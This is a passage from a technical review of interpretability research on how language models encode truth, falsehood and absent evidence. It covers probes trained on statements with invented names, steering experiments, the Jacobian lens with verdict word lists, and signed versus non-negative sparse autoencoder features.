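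If both "true" and "false" remain, the probabilities are not enough to rule out either label at the chosen error rate. This could happen because the evidence conflicts or because the probe is poor, so it doesn't show that the model has evidence for both.

### Accuracy and transfer

The 16 models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They include base models, which have only had general pretraining, and versions tuned for chat. Dies and colleagues later relabelled the three datasets, which cover city locations, medical treatments and word meanings.

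Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names in their "neither" statements. They counted how often letter sequences follow one another in real names, then generated new names from those frequencies. The statements include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every label is right and 0 for random guessing. With the best layer of each model, sAwMIL scored 0.98–1.00 on cities, 0.83–0.88 on medical treatments and 0.83–0.93 on word meanings. Asking the models directly worked much less well, with scores from −0.06 to 0.35 on word meanings, although small changes to the instructions could alter such scores considerably.

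Evaluating sAwMIL on the last token alone gave almost the same results as evaluating it on the whole statement. On these short sentences, the last token contains nearly all the information the trained probe uses, though training on all the tokens may still have helped.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a binary difference-of-means probe on true and false statements only, and used conformal prediction to turn unusual scores into the answer "neither". On city statements, its MCC was 0.66 for Llama-3-8B, 0.60 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.80 for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Errors on invented places could explain much of the gap between these results and 0.99. About 24% of the city statements are about such places, and a probe that classified every statement about a real city correctly but divided the rest evenly between "true" and "false" would have an MCC of 0.66.

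The binary probe can therefore score low even if it separates true from false statements very well. It lacks a way to recognise invented names, which it never saw in training. On word meanings, it identified only 7% of the "neither" statements for the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe on arbitrary text, because a confident "true" for a statement about Staakess is wrong. But the low scores are little evidence about whether the model represents truth and falsehood separately.

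A test on new topics is harder because a probe can't rely on vocabulary from its training dataset. The table shows MCCs averaged over the 16 models, with no abstentions.

| Trained on | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medical | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Probes trained on word meanings transferred best, averaging 0.81 on the other two datasets, compared with 0.63 for probes trained on cities. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted only the statements on which the probe didn't abstain, the averages rose to 0.86 for word meanings and 0.82 for cities. They also report that sAwMIL generalised better than TTPD, the probe that Bürger and colleagues built from a truth direction and a polarity direction.

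This transfer is good evidence that the probes detect more than the topic of each dataset, but part of it may come from the invented names. All three sets of "neither" statements use names made in much the same way, so a probe that learned to detect made-up words in one dataset should also detect them in the others. Reporting transfer separately for true versus false and for neither versus the rest would show how much of it depends on the invented names.

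The probes for true and false statements usually worked best in the second half of the network. In chat models, the two tended to do well at the same depths, while in base models the depths often differed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the mismatch as a sign that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically. The neither statements could also cause it, because each probe has to separate its own class from them. If they are closer to the false statements at some layer, the is-false probe has the harder task there, even if a single direction separates true from false.

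### How one truth line can produce two directions

The probes' geometry seems to offer more direct evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plot the cosine between the is-true and is-false directions, which would be −1 if they were exact opposites. They also report an effective rank of 1.93 for the directions. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, and is 1 if they all lie along one line and 2 if they spread evenly over a plane. They conclude that truth and falsehood need more than one direction.

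Having separate probes for true and false statements doesn't imply that a model encodes the two separately. A three-point example, which isn't from the paper, shows why. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0), false statements at (−1, 0), and statements that are neither, which use invented names, at (0, h). The first number is then an ordinary signed truth scale. The second is the same for true and false statements and separates both from the statements with invented names.

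With equal numbers of each kind of statement, a one-versus-rest probe based on mean differences has the directions

is-true = (1, 0) − [(−1, 0) + (0, h)]/2 = (1.5, −h/2)

is-false = (−1, 0) − [(1, 0) + (0, h)]/2 = (−1.5, −h/2)

The cosine between them is

cosine = (h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

Both directions point away from the neither statements, because each probe has to give those statements a low score. This shared component grows as the neither statements get further away. An SVM depends on the nearest points instead of the averages, so its cosines differ, but they also move away from −1.

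| h | Mean-difference cosine | SVM cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1.73 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |

In every row, the true and false statements lie on the same line, at the same distance from each other. Moving only the neither statements can make the is-true and is-false directions opposite, at right angles or anywhere in between. At h = 1.73, these two directions have an effective rank of 1.93 under the usual definition (the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values), and adding the is-neither direction gives exactly 2. A single truth scale would therefore also produce an effective rank close to 2 if statements with invented names lay some distance away from it.

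Suppose instead that a model had separate numbers for support and opposition. True statements would be at (1, 0), false ones at (0, 1) and statements without evidence at (0, 0). The mean-difference directions would be (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), with a cosine of −0.8. These directions are closer to opposite than those from the single truth scale at h = 3. At h = 1, the single scale gives the same cosine, because the three groups form the same triangle in both arrangements, apart from its size, position and rotation. No measurement of angles between these groups could then distinguish the two accounts.

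A fourth group of statements, with strong evidence both for and against, could test whether the model represents support and opposition as separate numbers. If it does, these statements should be near (1, 1), on the opposite side of the true–false line from statements with no evidence. If the model instead has a single truth scale and an extra dimension for invented names, a contested statement about a real city should be near the middle of the line. Running the probes on statements about familiar places, with credible reports for and against each one in the prompt, would therefore be a better test than computing another cosine similarity.

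In the example, when h = 0, the neither statements lie exactly between the true and false ones, so no single linear boundary can separate them from both. The is-neither probes performed well, so the neither statements must lie at least partly off the true–false line. Dies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they relabelled statements containing invented names as true and found that the probe's direction rotated.

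### Steering along the is-true direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether changing the activations along a probe's direction changes the model's output. In this test, which they call contrastive token intervention, they gave the model the start of a true statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". At one layer, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation of the last token, and in a separate run they subtracted the same amount. Each time, they recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of random tokens of the same length.

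The random tokens are a control. A large push in almost any direction can disturb a model's predictions, and this would affect the random endings as well as the correct one. The measure of interest is the difference between two differences:

effect = (correct ending after adding − correct ending after subtracting) − (random ending after adding − random ending after subtracting)

Say that adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.4 and subtracting it lowers it by 0.5, while the random ending rises and falls by 0.1. The effect is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. To compare different probes, the researchers set the size of the push to one or three standard deviations of each probe's own scores. They then divided the effect by the remaining variation, took its absolute value and pooled the results over all 48 combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for the larger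 push:

| Probe | Normalised effect (95% interval) | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 (0.116–0.193) | 24 of 48 |
| Ordinary SVM, is-true | 0.334 (0.267–0.402) | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 (0.332–0.491) | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 (0.357–0.520) | 41 of 48 |

The is-true direction clearly had more influence than the difference of means. Its advantage over TTPD is small, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. TTPD learns its truth direction from labels of +1 for true and −1 for false, so it uses the single signed scale that sAwMIL was meant to replace. If separate directions for truth and falsehood described these models better than a single scale, we might expect a bigger gap.

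The absolute value also removes the sign of the change in output, so a direction that made "Latvia" less likely would count as much as one that made it more likely. The result shows that the direction affects correct endings more than random ones, but not that adding the direction makes the model more truthful.

The published comparison steers sAwMIL only along is-true, so it can't establish separate manipulability, the strongest of the four senses of independence. An earlier version of the study also steered along is-false. It counted steering as successful when adding and subtracting a direction had opposite effects on the probability of the correct ending and those effects matched the most common pattern for that model. Excluding cases where the method failed completely, the average success rate was 80.1% for is-true and 76.2% for is-false. In the Gemma-2-9B models, adding and subtracting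 the direction changed the probability the same way, so neither probe gave any control over it.

Even the successes with is-false could occur without a separate mechanism for falsehood. In the three-point example, both directions have a component along the truth line (1.5 for is-true and −1.5 for is-false), so adding either one would move a statement along that line and could change the same correct answer.

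### Do invented names signal missing evidence?

The "neither" statements are supposed to represent claims about which the model has no evidence, but they also contain words that were not in the model's training data. A probe could separate them from true and false statements by detecting unfamiliar names, without assessing the claims, which would weaken the case for three categories.

Several results suggest that the is-neither probe responds to unfamiliar words at least some of the time. It often worked well in early layers. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, it could identify invented medical terms in early layers, while the probes for true and false peaked around layer 17. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers may be sensitive to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. The is-neither probe also sometimes responded to "Staakess" before the sentence had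 reached the name of a country, when there was not yet a claim for the model to have evidence about.

Statements containing real words can also fall near those containing invented ones. In Llama-3-8B, statements about moniliasis, a real medical condition, fell closer to the neither region than most true and false statements did. The model may contain little information about the condition, or the word may be rare enough to resemble an invented one. The position of the statements doesn't show which explanation is correct.

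*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper that uses the same kind of statements, describes them more cautiously as "intentionally unfamiliar claims" with no established real-world truth value. It does not treat them as a direct test of what was missing from the training data.

Familiarity also matters when the truth value is held fixed. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies and colleagues also put 100 statements in a prompt before asking models whether a further statement was true, false or neither. The 100 statements either used invented names or were about fictional things such as Bikini Bottom. With invented names in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Fictional statements generally had a smaller effect. Both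 kinds lack a real-world truth value, so the lack of one can't explain this difference.

Fictional statements don't settle the matter, though, since a model has evidence about what happens in the story. Separating unfamiliar names from missing evidence requires statements in which only one of the two is present:

| | Evidence available | No evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | "Paris is in France." | "The number of pigeons in Paris on 3 May 1911 was even." |
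| Invented names | "Staakess is in Marbate", after a passage that describes Staakess as a city in Marbate | "Staakess is in Marbate", with no other text |

The datasets for sAwMIL mostly cover the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the two explanations make the same prediction. If the is-neither probe tracks missing evidence, it should also respond to the pigeons and stop responding to Staakess once the prompt includes the facts. If it tracks unfamiliar names, it should not respond to the pigeons and should keep responding to Staakess even with the facts in the prompt.

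The answer would also change how to interpret the other two probes. In the three-point example, adding the is-true and is-false directions cancels the truth scale and leaves (0, −h), so the sum of the two scores depends only on the dimension that separates the "neither" statements from the true and false ones. If that dimension tracks available evidence, the sum is a rough measure of total evidence, but if it tracks unfamiliar names, the sum measures name familiarity. In that case, a statement about a well-known city would score as high when the model knows nothing relevant as when it has plenty of evidence on both sides.

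## Reading support and refutation through the model's own vocabulary

Truth probes learn from example statements, so features of the examples, such as invented names, can affect what a probe detects. Another approach needs no example statements. It scores an activation against every word in the model's vocabulary using the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A researcher can then add up the scores for words like "true" and "correct", do the same for "false" and "wrong", and treat the two totals as measures of support and refutation.

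### From an activation to a list of words

A language model ends with a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, which converts the residual stream into one score per token. A softmax then turns the scores into next-token probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to activations from layers before the last. It works fairly well in late layers but returns mostly noise in early ones, where the model represents information in different coordinates.

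The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in an earlier activation rises slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged them, which gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

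The activation is at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Later positions matter because an activation often affects words that come several tokens afterwards. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix, then applies the model's usual normalisation (norm) and the unembedding matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The lens gives every token a probability. The top-ranked tokens are those that the activation would make the model more likely to produce in an average context. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a vector for one token, and apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the activation. The lens therefore provides a linear probe for every token in the vocabulary, and nobody has to choose positive or negative examples.

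Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose raising one number in an activation by 1 raises the score for "France" by 2 in one passage but lowers it by 2 in another, where a different country fits. If these were the only two passages, the average effect would be zero, and the lens's score for "France" would not depend on that number.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these word vectors affect a model's reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements changed the answer as intended on 70% of 50 such prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

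The results outside Anthropic are more mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls the lens a useful approximation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. One commenter on the review tested a lens for Qwen2.5-7B as a detector of hidden hint-following. The lens scored 0.746 and a word-count method scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the commenter had required in advance. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested a much smaller and older model and found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared. That test used up to 150 passages instead of a thousand. But Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so the number of passages may not explain the failure.

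### Why there are no negative amounts of a word

A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so many combinations of word vectors can add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose among them by allowing only a few words, typically no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

For example, let the vector for "kind" be (1, 0) and the vector for "cruel" be (−0.6, 0.8). An activation of (−2, 0) has an inner product of −2 with "kind" and 1.2 with "cruel". The J-space doesn't allow −2 units of "kind", so the closest combination is 1.2 units of "cruel" and no "kind". The rest of the activation, (−1.28, −0.96), falls outside the J-space.

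The scores can still be negative before the softmax. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both readings by approximating a direction as a positive combination of a few words and listing the words with the highest and lowest inner products. The J-space has no negative amounts by definition, so their absence is not evidence that models store opposition to a concept as a separate positive quantity. Similarly, the complementary outputs of contrast-consistent search are not evidence that models treat truth and falsehood as complements.

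The J-space accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance at any layer, but it matters much more for what a model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then replaced one part with the corresponding part from another item. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part, even though the other part contained about 93% of the variance. It is therefore reasonable to use a lens to look for a verdict that a model is about to express, but the lens could easily miss evidence that the model uses in other ways.

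### Telling a model to ignore a concept

If a word's score measured support for a concept, we might expect an instruction against the concept to lower it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having Claude models copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an unrelated instruction. When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word at several layers in the middle of "crookedly", although the model copied the sentence as usual.

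They then compared instructions to think about a concept, instructions to ignore it and prompts with no instruction. A trial counted as positive if the concept reached the top of the list at any layer and position. The rate of positive trials was high with "think", lower but still clearly above zero with "ignore", and near zero with no instruction. Telling a model to ignore a concept can therefore make the concept more prominent in the activations.

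The prompts without an instruction also didn't name the concept, however, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the word. A follow-up test added prompts that mentioned the concept without saying what to do about it. For the tasks that involved categories and arithmetic, the results were roughly as follows:

| Prompt | How often the concept topped the list |
|---|---|
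| Concept not mentioned | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention |
| X mentioned, no instruction | On most trials |
| "Do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| "Concentrate on X" | Slightly more often than a bare mention |

Calling a concept irrelevant lowered its score compared with simply mentioning it, so the score probably rose above zero because the prompt named the concept. Forbidding the model to think about the concept had little effect on the score. An instruction against a concept can therefore seem to raise or lower its score depending on the baseline, and a prompt that simply mentions the concept is the fairer baseline.

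Telling the model not to think about a concept, rather than to think about it, hardly changed the concept's own score but brought up other words. In a test with 40 concepts, the concept appeared near the top of the list in nearly every trial under both instructions. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with "don't think" and "damn" in 82%, but neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. In the base model, before training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure to suppress the thought, but the words could also be a response to the instruction itself.

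A high score can also reflect a representation that helps the model avoid a word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one that implied France by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in early workspace layers (about 38–54% of the way through the model) hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake when asked for another country. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. In the earlier layers, the model seems to need a representation of France to rule it out, so a high score there doesn't mean the model will choose France.

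### Word lists for three kinds of verdict

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache used the lens to measure support and refutation in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*. They applied a ready-made lens to Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, and drew up three lists of words:

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Support (T) | true, correct, accurate, valid, confirmed, truth, factual |
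| Refutation (F) | false, incorrect, wrong, myth, invalid, inaccurate, impossible, mistaken |
| Hedging (I) | depends, maybe, unclear, uncertain, possibly, perhaps, disputed, unknown, debated, ambiguous |

The lists also included variants in spelling and spacing and some Chinese equivalents. The researchers left out "yes", "no" and "not" because these words had scored high in every condition of a pilot, including the controls. The refutation list therefore consists of explicit verdicts and doesn't cover the most common way of denying something in English.

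For each prompt, they read the activation at the second-to-last token and added up the lens probabilities for each list. They call each total a mass and work with its base-10 logarithm. A mass of 0.001 becomes −3, and a difference of 1, or one order of magnitude, means one mass is ten times the other.

T, I and F are the three values of neutrosophic logic, in which truth, indeterminacy and falsity can add up to more than 1. The raw masses can't total more than 1, because they come from a single softmax and the lists have no words in common. This limit matters little in practice when most of the probability goes to other words. To get three values that can each approach 1, the researchers take each log mass, subtract its average in a control condition, divide by the standard deviation (or 0.5, if that is larger), and apply a function that replaces negative results with 0 and compresses positive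 ones into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose all three masses average 10⁻⁶ in the control condition, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and rise to 10⁻⁵ for some prompt. Each mass is then two standard deviations above its average, which converts to a score of 0.96, and the three scores add up to 2.89. The words still have a combined probability of only 0.00003. A sum above one means that several lists scored well above the control, so its meaning depends on the choice of control.

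### How matched templates changed the results

The first experiment had three kinds of prompt, with 20 items each. In the conflict prompts, an authoritative source stated a true fact and a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". The false-belief prompts had the form "I believe [a common myth]. Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is". The answer to each control prompt was a fact, such as the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

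Refutation words had more mass in the conflict prompts than in the controls, by 3.33 orders of magnitude at layer 22 and 4.71 (a factor of about 50,000) at layer 26. The mass then fell towards the output, which looked like the model computing a verdict and then suppressing it. In the false-belief prompts, hedging words had more mass than refutation words for all 20 items, by an average of 3.1 orders of magnitude.

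But the prompts also differed in grammar. A word like "true" or "false" naturally follows "The claim that … is", while the name of a currency naturally follows a question about Italy's currency. The researchers therefore ran three controls that kept the wording of the original prompts as similar as possible.

| First interpretation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict increases refutation | Same template, but the weaker source agrees | Refutation words still rose 2.4–3.5 orders above the factual prompts |
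| False beliefs increase hedging | Same template, but with true beliefs | No significant difference in hedging at any layer |
| The model suppresses its verdict | Let the model continue the text for 12 tokens | 17 of 20 continuations stated a verdict |

In the agreement control, words for "false" became hundreds or thousands of times more probable even though both sources supported the claim, because the sentence called for a verdict. The effect specific to conflict on refutation words was only about tenfold, and its statistical significance was marginal.

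The same problem affects Gurnee and colleagues' comparison between "ignore" and no instruction. A word can gain mass because it appears in the prompt or because the grammar allows it, and if the baseline lacks those features, the increase looks like evidence. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues report all three of their original interpretations with the controls that overturned them, so their study is a useful warning for anyone planning to use word lists with a lens.

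### The balance between refutation and support

The measure that survived the controls is the difference between two log masses:

B = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T

B is positive when refutation words have more mass than support words, so it has the opposite sign to a balance defined as support minus opposition. If a template multiplies both masses by 1,000, each logarithm rises by 3 and B stays the same, but B changes when evidence raises one mass relative to the other.

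The conflict and agreement prompts contained the same 20 claims in the same template and differed in whether the weaker source denied or confirmed the claim. B separated them at all nine layers in the analysis. These are the averages at five of the layers:

| Layer | B when the weaker source denies | B when both sources agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.57 | −0.84 | 2.41 |
| 23 | 1.60 | −1.65 | 3.25 |
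| 25 | 1.72 | −1.58 | 3.30 |
| 27 | 1.26 | −1.47 | 2.73 |
| 29 | 0.78 | −1.27 | 2.05 |

The difference was about three orders of magnitude at layers 23 to 26 and fell to 1.65 by layer 30. The sign of B alone correctly classified 18 of 20 conflict prompts and 17 of 20 agreement prompts. Comparing the two versions of each claim did slightly better, with a higher B for the conflict version in 19 of 20 cases. This comparison is also safer, because B = 0 isn't necessarily neutral. The refutation list has one more word than the support list, and some words are much more common than others, which could shift B by a constant amount in every prompt.

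Compared with agreement, conflict raised the refutation mass by about one order of magnitude, while B rose by about three at layers 23 to 26. The support mass must therefore have fallen by roughly two orders. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that the denial reduced support more than it increased refutation, a difference that B alone can't show.

They also mean that the conflict prompts didn't produce the state in which support and refutation are both strong. Although the prompts contained evidence on both sides, refutation words had about 50 times as much mass as support words at layer 25, so the model had largely resolved the conflict in favor of refutation by that point.

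All the claims in the conflict prompts were true, and the more authoritative source said so, but the model frequently continued the text by calling them false. The researchers conclude that the model gives too much weight to the last source mentioned. In this experiment, B therefore reflected the verdict the model was about to give, regardless of whether the claim was true. The denial always came last and always from the weaker source, so reversing the order would be a simple way to check whether its position or its source matters.

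The mere mention of verdict words is another possible cause. If the weaker source denies a claim by calling it "false" or "a myth", the word may persist in the activations, just as "citrus fruits" did in the copying task. A prompt in which the last source calls the claim "not false" would test this. B should be negative for this prompt if it tracks the evidence and positive if it tracks the word.

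B was also 0.6 to 1.0 orders higher for common myths than for true beliefs at every layer, although the user claimed to believe both. This comes closer to a signal about truth, because no source in the prompt denies the myth. But the refutation list includes the word "myth", and text about common myths often contains words like "myth" and "false". The model may have learned this association without evaluating each claim, much as truth probes can pick up the association between Paris and France.

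### Does the measurement require independent values?

Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues argue that the independence of truth and falsity is an "empirical necessity", because forcing the masses to add up to one would have hidden the template's effect. The table below illustrates this with invented masses, and its last column gives refutation as a share of the two masses combined.

| Prompt | Support | Refutation | B | Refutation share |
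|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Verdict template, no evidence | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Verdict template, both sources agree | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Verdict template, last source denies | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.99 |

The verdict template raises both masses by a factor of 1,000 in the second row, but the share stays at 0.50, so a researcher who had only the shares would not see the increase. The separate masses also show that refutation words are 100 times more probable in the third row than in the first, even though both sources support the claim. Researchers should therefore keep the separate masses, because normalising them discards information that can reveal a flaw in the experiment.

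"Necessity" is too strong, though, because the separate masses made the first experiment misleading. The researchers had interpreted the high refutation mass as a response to conflict, and they discovered the mistake by using matched prompts. If they had measured only B from the start, they wouldn't have needed to correct for a template that raises both masses equally.

The result that survived also doesn't need independent values. B depends only on the ratio of refutation to support, so anyone can recover it from the share in the last column:

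B = log₁₀ [share / (1 − share)]

For a share of 0.99, this gives 2. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the log-odds of "false" against "true", which an ordinary probability model provides. The researchers point out that renormalising leaves B unchanged. They leave comparisons with simple log-odds between two words, the logit lens and a linear truth probe to future work, so the study doesn't show that the neutrosophic approach measures anything these methods would miss.

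In these experiments, the total that B leaves out mostly measured whether the sentence called for a verdict, which a sentence can do even when there is no evidence. The total could still be useful if it also reflects the amount of evidence. To test this, researchers could keep the template fixed and vary the number of sources on each side. If support and refutation are separate records, adding a source that confirms the claim should raise the support mass without lowering the refutation mass.

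Whether the masses are independent also depends on what "independent" means. They are independent in the weak sense that their sum can vary up to the limit set by the softmax. They are not statistically independent across these prompts, because the template raised both together and the denial appears to have moved them in opposite directions. The study didn't compare the directions of the two sets of word vectors.

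It also didn't test whether support and refutation can be changed separately, because the researchers didn't change any activations. Future work could start with Gurnee and colleagues' method of exchanging word vectors. To see whether refutation can change on its own, researchers could raise the "false" component while holding the "true" component fixed, then compare each word's output score with that of a neutral word.

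The evidence so far comes from one small model, with 20 items per condition, fixed templates and a single position in each prompt. That position was close to where the verdict would appear, so it is hard to tell a stored assessment of the claim from a prediction of the next word. Still, the large and consistent difference in B is convincing evidence that the model's verdict can be read before the output layer.

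### Asking models to state the three values

Asking a model for its truth, indeterminacy and falsity values is much easier than reading them from activations. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, 66 of 100 answers from OpenAI models had three values that added up to more than one. The rate was highest, at 95%, for the claim that a lie told to save someone's life is both right and wrong, where the contradiction is already in the wording.

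Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 add up to more than one five times out of six, or about 83% of the time. The paper gives this figure as one half and concludes that 66% shows a preference for high sums, but 66% is below the correct figure. *From Scalars to Tensors*, which tested models from five other companies, found sums above one in 84% of answers, almost exactly the random rate. Models don't choose these numbers at random, so we can't learn much from either comparison about how they assess a statement.

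Values can also be correlated even when the prompt allows the model to set each one independently. In the OpenAI models' answers, truth and indeterminacy had a correlation of −0.82. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* describes the sums as a result of the freedom the prompt allows, not as a measurement of a variable inside the model. The lens study attempts to make that kind of measurement.

Three unconstrained scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity can still fail to separate different kinds of uncertainty. *From Scalars to Tensors* found that Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave truth 0, indeterminacy 1 and falsity 0 to both "This sentence is false" and a claim that the number of stars in the universe is even. When the prompt also requested a description of what the model couldn't evaluate, the model's output cited a problem of self-reference for the paradox and the impossibility of counting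 every star for the star claim.

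## Signed and unsigned features in sparse autoencoders

Anyone who uses a probe or a word list has to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features, often tens of thousands of them, from unlabelled activations. Totalling support and opposition separately requires meaningful axes, and these features are one candidate. However, the number of features an SAE finds depends partly on whether its design allows negative feature values, and most designs don't. Finding two features for positive and negative sentiment therefore may not show that the model itself represents them as two things rather than one.

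### How an SAE encodes an activation

The encoder gives every feature a score for an activation h, and a rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

u = W·h + c

z = rule(u)

ĥ = D·z + b

Each row of W holds the weights for one feature's score, each column of D is one feature's direction, and b and c are constant vectors. Training adjusts all four so that the reconstruction ĥ stays close to h while only a few values in z differ from zero. Three rules are common:

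| Rule | Value of feature i |
|---|---|
| ReLU | u_i if it is positive, otherwise 0 |
| JumpReLU | u_i if it reaches a positive threshold, otherwise 0 |
| TopK | u_i if it is positive and among the k highest scores, otherwise 0 |

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that each rule results from one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, under a penalty with two parts. One part limits the number or size of the active features, and the other forbids negative values. A rule can keep the first part and drop the second, so sparsity doesn't require non-negative values.

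Even without the rule against negative scores, TopK would rarely keep one, because the highest few of several thousand scores are normally positive. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that when k is large, the kth highest score is often negative, and the rule sets it to zero.

### One axis, two features

Suppose a model represents sentiment along a single direction d, with a positive review at 3d, a neutral one at 0 and a negative one at −2d. A non-negative feature with direction d takes the values 3, 0 and 0 on these reviews, so the SAE reconstructs the negative review as neutral. To represent the negative review as well, the SAE needs a second feature with direction −d, which takes the value 2 for that review and 0 for the others.

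In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes with synthetic activations. They combined 128 axes, each positive 70% of the time it was active and negative the other 30%. They then calculated the factor, or slope, that best fit the recovered values to the true ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means the recovered values are almost useless.

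| SAE | Features | Slope, positive end | Slope, negative end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Non-negative | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The non-negative SAE failed to recover the rarer end of each axis when it had one feature per axis, but with two it recovered both ends about as well as a signed SAE half its size.

One non-negative feature can also cover both ends if the zero point is moved. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the best SAE for data that vary along a single line, when training penalises the sum of the feature values. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the constant b is the median of the data. One feature is enough if more than half of the data lie at one extreme. Otherwise, the SAE needs two features with exactly opposite directions.

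In the sentiment example, suppose that 60% of reviews are neutral, 20% are at −2d and 20% are at 3d. With the constant at neutral, the two features have an average total value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. In a collection of complaints, where 60% of reviews are at −2d, 20% are neutral and 20% are at 3d, the average would be 1.8. Moving the constant to −2d and using one feature lowers it to 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. Neutral reviews then have a value of 2, and a value of 0 means that the review is negative. The number of features and the meaning of zero can therefore differ between collections even when the model represents sentiment in the same way.

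Real SAEs contain many opposite pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they looked for a partner with opposite encoder weights and an opposite decoder direction, and multiplied the cosine similarity of the pair's encoder weights by that of their decoder directions. An exactly opposite partner gives a score of −1 × −1 = 1. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

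To find out whether SAE training had created these frequently active features, Sun and colleagues removed the space those features spanned from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, which had very few such features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of rarer features, many frequently active features still appeared. The frequent signals therefore come from the model, but the model doesn't necessarily split each of them in two. As Dorrell points out, the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values.

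The two halves of a pair also needn't have opposite meanings. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one half or the other of several such pairs and asked a language model to judge which half's examples the output resembled. The judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These pairs seem to track which of two topics is current, so it would be a mistake to label one half "for" and the other "against".

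### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues remove the ban on negative values by selecting scores by their size alone:

z_i = u_i if |u_i| is among the k largest, otherwise 0

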